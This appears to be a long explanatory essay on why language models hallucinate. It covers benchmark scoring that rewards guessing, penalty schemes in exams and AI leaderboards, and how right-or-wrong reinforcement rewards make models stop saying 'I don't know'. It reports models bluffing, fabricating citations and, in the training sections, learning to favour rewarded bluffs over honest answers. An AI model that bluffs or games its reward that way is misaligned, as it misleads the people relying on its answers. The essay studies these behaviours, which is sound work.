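Ten benchmarks are a small sample. The larger collections behind two of these leaderboards contain hundreds more, and some, like BBQ, reward "I don't know". But developers care about the ten. Google and OpenAI have both announced new models with scores on several of them. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same grading in four other widely used benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

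### Two OpenAI models on the same test

SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much accuracy can leave out. Developers often report accuracy as the headline result, though the benchmark's designers did not intend that. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on the benchmark.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
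| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores almost five points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini answers, it is right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. OpenAI's own earlier figures, which Kalai and colleagues quote in a blog post, show the same pattern. GPT-5-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

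GPT-5-mini's abstentions explain its lower accuracy. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, it scored 21.8%, slightly higher than o4-mini. The comparison can't show why one model abstains so much more than the other, because they differ in many ways. It also doesn't quite fit the claim about selection, because OpenAI released the newer GPT-5-mini even though it did worse than its predecessor on this measure.

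### What a simple check costs

Comparing a model with a more cautious version of itself removes most of those differences. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the version described here, the questions came with no information about how the answers would be scored.

The cautious version used a consistency check. A model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it said "I don't know". The idea is that a model making up a date will probably make up a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

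| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The paper gives each model's accuracy and its accuracy minus its error rate. The error rates here are the difference between the two, so rounding may put them off by a point.)

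The check cut errors for all four models, by about two thirds for the first three. It also lowered accuracy for all four, because some correct answers were lucky or unstable and did not come up twice. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points and its error rate by 30, a trade that most people who rely on its answers would accept. On an accuracy leaderboard, though, the same change looks worse, and Grok 4 would drop from level with GPT-5 to just below an unchecked Claude Opus 4.5.

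Claude Opus 4.5 already abstained on about a third of the questions before the check, which partly explains why it had the lowest accuracy. Its error rate was well below those of GPT-5 and Grok 4. However, all four models ran on default settings, so comparing each model before and after the check is more reliable than ranking the models against each other.

The experiment measures how much caution lowers a model's score, but not whether developers refuse to accept lower scores. When the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, the same check raised the scores of all four models.

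### Does the grading cause the guessing?

The dominance proof is correct, and the survey leaves little doubt that many prominent benchmarks reward guessing, but it is much less certain that such scoring is why models still hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues write in their blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations but set the wrong incentives. In a talk presenting their 2025 work, Santosh Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". The 2026 experiment added evidence about scores, but none about developers' decisions. Evidence of selection could come from records of developers rejecting a more cautious version of a model because its accuracy was lower. Alternatively, a developer could build two models from the same starting point, choosing between versions by accuracy for one and by a score that counts errors for the other, and then compare how often they hallucinate.

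Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, similarly criticizes the theory for naming both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them by experiment. He tried to separate them by giving 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, some only pretrained and others at later stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, but not in those that were only pretrained. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points.

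That is hard to explain by missing knowledge alone, because a model has the same knowledge whether or not the prompt asks for citations. But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. He concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a result of rewarding models for answers that look well sourced. Models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they don't have. Even a clearer result would not have settled the question about leaderboards, because the reward he has in mind comes from readers who like citations and don't check them, whereas an accuracy benchmark checks the answer.

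A second difficulty is that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, while accuracy remained the usual headline score. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 4.2% for that Google model in November 2026, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the company's questions correctly. The figure comes from a different benchmark, so it can't be compared with the SimpleQA results, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaderboards force developers to build models that bluff.

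This evidence does not rule out the weaker claim that accuracy grading slows progress, but that claim is difficult to test. Critics of accuracy grading can blame it if hallucination rates stop falling, and if rates keep falling, they can say that rates would have fallen faster without it.

Developers evidently respond to other pressures too. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) mention that Anthropic has used an evaluation that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Ravikumar separates the signal a model receives in training, the scores by which people rank finished models, and the decisions companies make about their products. Leaderboards act mainly on the second. He calls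 benchmark reform "necessary, not sufficient" for closing the gap in reliability, but also says that training for honesty has already narrowed it. Developers did that training without waiting for leaderboards to change.

### Guessing, or not knowing that one doesn't know

The word "guessing" suggests answering despite doubt. But a model that doesn't recognize its own ignorance would give the same wrong answers without choosing to guess, and a better grading rule would not by itself enable it to identify which answers to withhold.

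*If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (Naru News, 2026) describes Anthropic research that found some evidence of this kind of failure inside a model. An internal circuit produced "I don't know" by default, but a familiar name switched it off. When the name was familiar but the model did not know the answer, it made something up. This looks more like mistaken recognition than an attempt to earn points.

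The consistency check gives a rough idea of how common the two kinds of error are. Most of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 disappeared when the model had to repeat itself, so these models' answers contained usable signs of doubt that the models had not acted on. That supports Kalai and colleagues. But among the answers that passed the check, about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's were still wrong. Two random guesses at a date would almost never agree, so many of these errors are probably closer to false beliefs. (Some may be weak hunches that happened to come up twice.)

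The models' responses to instructions don't distinguish between the explanations either. DeepSeek-V3 gave three false birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew, and the four larger models answered too often even when the prompt offered 75% or 90% of the credit for abstaining. A test-taker weighing the rewards would have abstained more often, but a model that developers had long selected for accuracy might guess out of habit regardless of the prompt.

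In their blog post, Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easy for a model to recognize its limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence. They say that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. The example fits a model with no knowledge of a subject better than one that partly recognizes a name, which is the case where the Anthropic research found problems.

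They also argue that better knowledge will not solve the problem, because some questions have no findable answer, however capable the model. Accuracy will therefore never reach 100%, and there will always be something to guess at. They are right, so the incentive will persist, but it will matter less if better knowledge and search leave few such questions in practice.

Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, objects that OpenAI's explanation confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. This criticism applies more to a loose summary of the argument than to the argument itself, because the pretraining theorem is about the gap between fluency and validity. A model can sound right by learning the patterns in language, but it will still state falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern.

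*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about grading, but argues that training on human ratings also rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct, and that models lack a way to estimate what they don't know. The evidence on this training is mixed, since Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

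In an article for The Conversation, Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, blames the economics of consumer AI. A fast, overconfident answer takes less computing than one the model has checked, so a company that wants to keep its costs down has a reason to prefer the fast answer however benchmarks are scored. The consistency check illustrates his point because it requires two answers and a judgment instead of one answer. With different scoring, such a check could improve a model's leaderboard score, but the company would still have to run it for every user.

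## Penalties for wrong answers, in exams and benchmarks

An examiner can take away the reason to guess by taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with a probability q of being right then earns

q − L(1 − q)

points on average. That is more than the zero for abstaining only if

q > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A test-taker who wants the highest expected score should answer when her chance of being right is above t and abstain when it is below.

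| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average points from an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, where any guess is worth making. In the last row, one error cancels nine correct answers, so even an answer that is 80% likely to be right loses a point on average. Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of risking a wrong classification.

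Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, the examiner can add L to each score and divide by 1 + L. The scores become 1, t and 0, where t = L/(1 + L). This changes neither the best choice on any question nor the ranking of the test-takers. Deducting three points for an error is therefore equivalent to giving three quarters of a point for "I don't know".

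The formula assumes that the test-taker can estimate her chance of being right, cares only about her average score, and answers only when that chance is above t. People and language models depart from these assumptions in different ways.

### What penalties do in human exams

Until 2016, the SAT, a US college admissions test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. But guessing still raised the expected score of any student with more than a 20% chance of being right. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of picking correctly from the other four, and would gain about 0.06 points on average by guessing.

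Some people leave such questions blank anyway. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people practice questions from SAT subject tests and varied whether wrong answers were penalized. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but when there was one, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were just as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores.

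Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam, where much more was at stake than in Baldiga's study. *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) found that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates. The study compares exams before and after the change, so its conditions were less controlled than Baldiga's, but the two results agree.

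*Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2016) nevertheless defends penalties, using a model of how candidates decide whether to answer in Turkey's university entrance exam. Women and high-ability candidates were more averse to risk, which lowers their scores when errors are penalized. But this effect was small, and the penalty made scores considerably more accurate by discouraging guesses.

The disagreement over penalties for wrong answers is about which distortion matters more. A penalty makes scores depend partly on candidates' willingness to gamble, while removing it makes scores depend more on lucky guesses. The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the penalty in its 2016 redesign, so the best strategy for all candidates, cautious or not, is now to answer every question.

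Tony Gardner-Medwin developed certainty-based marking at University College London. Students answer each question and say how sure they are on a three-level scale, so they don't have to choose between answering and leaving a blank.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best level when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
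| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

A student who is 70% sure expects 0.7 marks at level 1, 0.8 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 3, so she does best by choosing level 2. The scheme works like a coarse proper scoring rule, rewarding her for reporting the right band of confidence but not for distinguishing 70% from 75%. A cautious student can still miss out on marks by choosing too low a level, but at level 1 she gets credit for correct answers and loses nothing for wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reported that these marks measured medical students' performance more reliably than a count of correct answers.

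### A benchmark that subtracts errors

The best-known AI benchmark with a penalty, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), uses L = 1. Its 6,000 factual questions, written with the help of an AI question generator, cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without web search. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero.

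The instructions given to models rank admitting ignorance above giving a wrong answer, but don't specify how much better it is. This implies that L is above zero, but not that t is 50%.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% correctly but scored lower because they made more errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but still scored higher than GPT-5, because it gave wrong answers to only about a quarter of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

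Jackson and colleagues regard the high rank of a program that never answers as a limitation, and suggest reducing the penalty to half a point. That would raise the scores of models that guess, but also lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 33%. The high rank isn't really a fault in the rule, because if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

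Scores have risen quickly since then. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first in spring 2026 with a net score of 33. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% right, but came third with a net score of 20, which means it got about 37% wrong. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40, and by about September it had given GPT-6 Astra 44.

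GPT-6 Astra improved on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly by making fewer bad guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by four points. Caution and knowledge can therefore improve together, although one comparison between two releases doesn't show what OpenAI changed.

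In October 2026 the company replaced the questions with a harder set of 3,000, so newer scores aren't comparable with those above. The standings at the start of November, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon. (Voss's figure of 4.2% for Carbon is close to Argon's here, so it may come from a different setting or confuse the two models.)

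The order of the leading models depends on the penalty. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% right, and its net score implies about 22% wrong. Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would lead by nine points with no penalty, but Carbon leads by eight at L = 1. If the same answers were scored at L = 3, Carbon would have about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2. A buyer could reasonably choose Fable 5.1 for brainstorming and Carbon for checking drug doses.

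### Who reports the errors

Some developers now publish more than accuracy. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (a report published with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score of the same kind. OpenAI has published error rates alongside accuracy for GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of a developer still using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure.

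Kalai and colleagues think a few extra tests of uncertainty won't be enough, so they want developers of the widely used evaluations to change the scoring. Ravikumar similarly wants every benchmark to score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to report abstention rates and calibration measures beside accuracy.

Artificial Analysis' headline ranking has moved slightly in this direction. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in that ranking, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. For a model that gets 60% right and 5% wrong, a wrong answer on that part of the index loses about 1.5 times as much as a right answer gains, compared with abstaining. Another 10% of the weight goes to a version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives no credit for abstaining.

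### Telling the model the rule

A hidden penalty for wrong answers can reward caution, but test-takers can't adjust to its size. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, questions that state how the examiner will score correct answers, errors and abstentions. A model could then guess when told that errors carry no penalty and abstain when told that they carry a large one, as students do. Existing benchmarks could adopt this method by keeping their questions and adding a sentence about scoring.

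They also recommend testing each model at several penalties. A single penalty shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below one threshold. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t. A model that acts as if its chance of being right is r will answer whenever t is below r. If we average its score over all values of t from 0 to 1, a right answer gives 1 − (1 − r)²/2 and a wrong one gives (1 − r²)/2. This average equals half the Brier score, written as 1 minus the squared error so that higher is better, plus half a point if the answer is right. A model would therefore get the best expected score across the whole range by acting on its true chance of being right.

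The experiment with the consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree, had a second half that stated the rule. These are the average scores per question on SimpleQA at L = 1:

| Model | Rule unstated | Unstated, with check | Rule stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
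| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score, and adding the check raised it further. Kalai and colleagues found that with a stated rule, the check helped all four models at every penalty they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). The check lowers the score on an ordinary accuracy leaderboard, but a developer targeting an open-rubric leaderboard would have no reason to reject it.

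Two details narrow that result. At L = 0 the researchers used a different procedure, because a model told never to abstain can't do so when its answers disagree. The model chose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy slightly. At L = 1, the table shows that the check helped even without a stated rule, because the penalty alone rewarded caution. Stating the penalty also let models answer when unsure if errors carried no penalty, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%.

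At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. We can see why by writing the score as

coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if the model is right more often than t when it chooses to answer.

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, so they weren't ignoring the rule. But they still abstained too little, either because they overestimated their chances of being right or because they failed to apply the threshold to those estimates.

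### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these possibilities in smaller models whose training is public. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, taken from three stages of post-training in four model families. Moon asked them 500 short factual questions, varying the stated threshold and whether the prompt included the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

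The average share of questions on which the models abstained was as follows.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule would abstain at least as often at the higher threshold. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Most of the models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold, so an evaluator who saw only the jump to 91% might wrongly conclude that they had become sensitive to the penalty for errors.

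Other wordings had large effects too. At the same threshold, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another 10%. A sentence that merely allowed the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold at all, produced 55%. Stating the rule as point penalties gave 24%. The equivalence between penalties and partial credit is exact for an ideal test-taker, but a model may respond to the phrasing. (Moon corrected a slip in the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 instead of 3.)

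One possible defense of the models is that a 93% abstention rate leaves little room to abstain more. A model that believed it had less than a 50% chance on almost every question would be right to abstain on those questions at all three thresholds. Moon accepts that this explanation mostly fits the flat figures with the extra line. The final version of OLMo 3, one of the four families, abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. When forced to answer those, it was right 32% of the time, so caution was often justified.

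But the explanation doesn't cover the prompts without the extra line. On those prompts, some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one. A model following the rule would not do this if its confidence in an answer stayed fixed. These reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one checkpoint. Random variation in decisions could account for some of them, and stating a threshold might conceivably change a model's confidence.

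Moon also removed the need for models to estimate their own chances of being correct. Each prompt included the model's earlier answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer. Poor self-assessment therefore can't be the whole problem, though some models gave considerable weight to their own assessment of the answer rather than relying only on the stated probability.

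### Applying the threshold from outside

A developer could apply the rule with a simple program instead of asking the model to apply it. The model always answers, and in a separate conversation the developer asks it whether that answer is true or false. Using questions with known answers, the developer measures how often the model is right at each level of probability it gives to "true", and corrects the probability to match. The program releases the answer if the corrected probability is above t, and otherwise replaces it with an abstention.

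With this external threshold, raising t can never lead to more answers. In Moon's experiments, the share of questions answered fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At t = 0.5, where an abstention earns half a point, the method scored 9.2 more points per 100 questions than abstaining on every question would, while the prompt with the extra line scored only 2.5 more. Most of the method's advantage over the prompt probably came from answering more questions, rather than from better choosing which ones to answer.

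At the higher thresholds, neither method gained much over constant abstention. At t = 0.75, the external threshold scored 1.2 points per 100 above constant abstention and the prompt scored 0.8 above, but the difference between them was too small to distinguish from zero. At t = 0.9, both scored within a point of constant abstention.

These results used a correction fitted to questions from the same collection as the test. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and half from PopQA, which asks about people and things ranging from famous to obscure. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the program released 29% of answers, but fewer than 75% of these were right. It therefore scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question, and 7.1 points per 100 worse than the prompt with the extra line. Answers given with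 the same level of confidence were evidently less likely to be right on PopQA than on TriviaQA.

In the other direction, the correction was too cautious, which did less harm. It beat the prompt by 10.4 points at t = 0.5, and there was no clear difference at t = 0.75. The external threshold is therefore a good remedy for a developer who has labelled examples of the questions users will ask. But a general-purpose chatbot gets questions of every kind, and its developer may not know when they no longer resemble the examples.

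### Do larger models follow the rule?

Moon also ran exploratory tests on eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 points. Four of the models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, so they could have abstained much more, but none of those four rose by more than 3.4 points. Two of the eight, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, used the threshold to a fair degree when the prompt supplied the probability, but barely used it when deciding about their own answers.

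The much larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to the penalties, but still scored below zero at the two highest ones. On a checked version of SimpleQA, Moon's small models also scored below zero at those penalties, and none abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75. This suggests that the larger models have an advantage, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to measure how much of it is due to size.

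Other studies that Moon reviews also had mixed results. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the confidence threshold they were given rose, but GPT-4o already abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it had more than a 10% chance of being right. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that abstention rates barely changed with the stated penalty. In multiple-choice tests by Wu and colleagues (2025), frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but less often than they should have to maximize their expected score. They made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

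That last result fits the success of the external threshold. Many models can produce a usable estimate of their chances of being right and can compare two numbers, but don't reliably do both while answering a question. Training that rewards abstention directly might teach them to combine the two steps.

### When nobody states a threshold

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary prompts are more realistic in this respect than open rubrics. An error about an acronym matters less than one about how many people an elevator can carry, and a good assistant would have to infer the stakes from the question. A model could follow stated confidence thresholds perfectly and still set poor ones when none is given.

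One way to test this is to apply a penalty without announcing it. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial systems this way, each of which searches a customer's documents before answering. They used 1,000 questions and a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. For 18 questions, the documents did not contain the answer, so the right response was to decline. They counted any answer to those questions as an error, even a true one, because the system could not have found it in the documents.

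Google's system was the most accurate, with 96.8% right, and almost never abstained. OpenAI's got 94.8% right and abstained on 3.3%. The penalty reversed their order, giving OpenAI's system 0.862 points per question and Google's 0.793. Some of that gap comes from counting some true answers as errors. If only false answers lost points, OpenAI's system would still lead, but only by about 0.87 to 0.85. Even the original gap just missed the study's standard for statistical significance.

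The systems differed much more on the 18 unanswerable questions, which Do Rosario and colleagues asked three times each. Google's system answered 53 times out of 54, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which is a reason to treat the results with care, but its system finished last of the three on the penalized score. It abstained on 11.1% of all questions, including many that its documents could have answered. It lost more points by abstaining than it saved, even with a penalty of 4.

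## How right-or-wrong rewards train models to answer

Developers decide how to respond to a finished model's benchmark score, but in reinforcement learning the score is used to change the model directly. Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts these fixed rules with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where noisier scores come from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer.

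Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for RLVR. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and a program marks each one. To calculate each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess reinforces the reasoning that led to it as well as the final number.

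Training makes answers that happened to score well more likely, along with the habits they share, such as always giving an answer. The exam taker fills in every blank because he knows that a wrong answer carries no penalty, but the model can develop the same habit without knowing this or thinking about rewards. Such habits can persist after training, when answers are no longer scored.

### A group with one correct answer

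Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question. One is correct, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33.

| Answer | Number in group | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | −0.38 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |

Although each wrong answer has the same advantage as the abstention, the six wrong answers and the correct one all commit to an answer. The advantages of those seven add up to +0.38, while the abstention has −0.38. If the model learns general habits as well as particular answers, it learns to answer rather than abstain.

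Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0 makes no difference if abstentions get −1 too. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this version of the binary reward, which produces the same advantages, +2.65 and −0.38. A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if abstentions don't receive it too, as in a three-way reward.

Training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If seven of the eight answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only +0.38, so a lucky guess at a hard question counts seven times as much as a routine success on an easy one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a question as a whole has the most effect when half its answers are correct.

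### Why "I don't know" dies out

If none of the eight answers is correct, every reward equals the average and the group has no effect on the model. Some developers discard such groups to save computing time, and *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) does the same. Many of these questions are beyond the model's ability, and "I don't know" would be the best reply to them. Because no reward is lower than an abstention's, an abstention can never have a positive advantage. Its advantage is negative if another answer in its group is correct and zero if none is.

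In the long run, right-or-wrong rewards train a model to answer even questions it has little chance of getting right. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, about 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer, and only those groups change the model.

A formula that Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive for GRPO makes this more precise. Let a be the share of the model's replies that are abstentions, q the chance that an answer is right, and n the number of replies in a group. With a binary reward, and without the division by the standard deviation, the expected push towards answering is

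(n − 1) × a(1 − a) × q.

This is positive whenever q is above zero, which is also when guessing beats abstaining on a right-or-wrong exam. The push weakens as a approaches zero, but it never reverses.

Once abstention becomes rare, it is also hard to restore. When a model abstains one time in eight, about two thirds of groups of eight responses contain at least one abstention. At a rate of 1%, only 8% of groups do, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% do. If a developer starts rewarding abstention at that point, most groups will contain no abstention to reinforce.

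Bottman and Oblomkov observed a similar disappearance when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles. The model had to say whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. They deliberately gave a fixed reward for saying "yes" without a proof, which was a bluff whenever the right answer was "no". In nine runs, they rewarded an honest "no" only some of the time, chosen at random, with odds that kept its average reward below the bluff's however much the model improved. Honest attempts became rare within 40 to 80 training steps, and by the end the model said "no" to at most a fifth of the puzzles where that was right.

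In nine matching runs, a program rewarded an honest "no" only if the model gave a valid justification, so the model could earn more by getting better at the puzzles. In five of these runs, the model ended up saying "no" to at least 60% of the puzzles where "no" was correct. Honesty recovered only if the model improved enough before honest attempts became too rare to reinforce.

### Refusals before and after training

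Wei and colleagues tested the effect of a binary reward on two models that initially abstained on about 15% of factual questions, averaged over four question sets. The models answered from memory.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
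| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |

Both models became more accurate and almost stopped abstaining. For each additional correct answer, Qwen gave about 1.5 additional wrong answers and Llama gave more than two. Both would score higher on an accuracy leaderboard but lower on a benchmark that subtracts errors.

A model that almost never abstains after training can still make fewer errors than before. When Wei and colleagues also gave the models documents to consult, training cut Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, even though it abstained on only 0.1% of questions afterwards. Llama had become so much better at using the documents that its gain in correct answers exceeded its drop in abstentions. Qwen's wrong answers, however, rose from 46.5% to 50.1%.

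Training on mathematics can also reduce refusals on questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested them on mathematics problems with missing information and on factual questions that nobody can answer. Refusals fell for every model on all three test sets. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The Llama model refused at most 1% of the questions in any set after training.

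Every test question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, so the models had been given the option to refuse. However, Shi and colleagues counted only that exact phrase, in the required format, as a refusal. A response that explained that the problem lacked information but did not use the phrase would have counted as an answer.

Shi and colleagues trained with PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group, so the effect isn't limited to GRPO. But this experiment alone can't show whether the reward or the choice of questions caused the effect, because every training problem had an answer and refusing was never right. When they replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, three of the four models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions, which suggests that both the reward and the questions matter.

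### Reasoning models and invented tools

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from.

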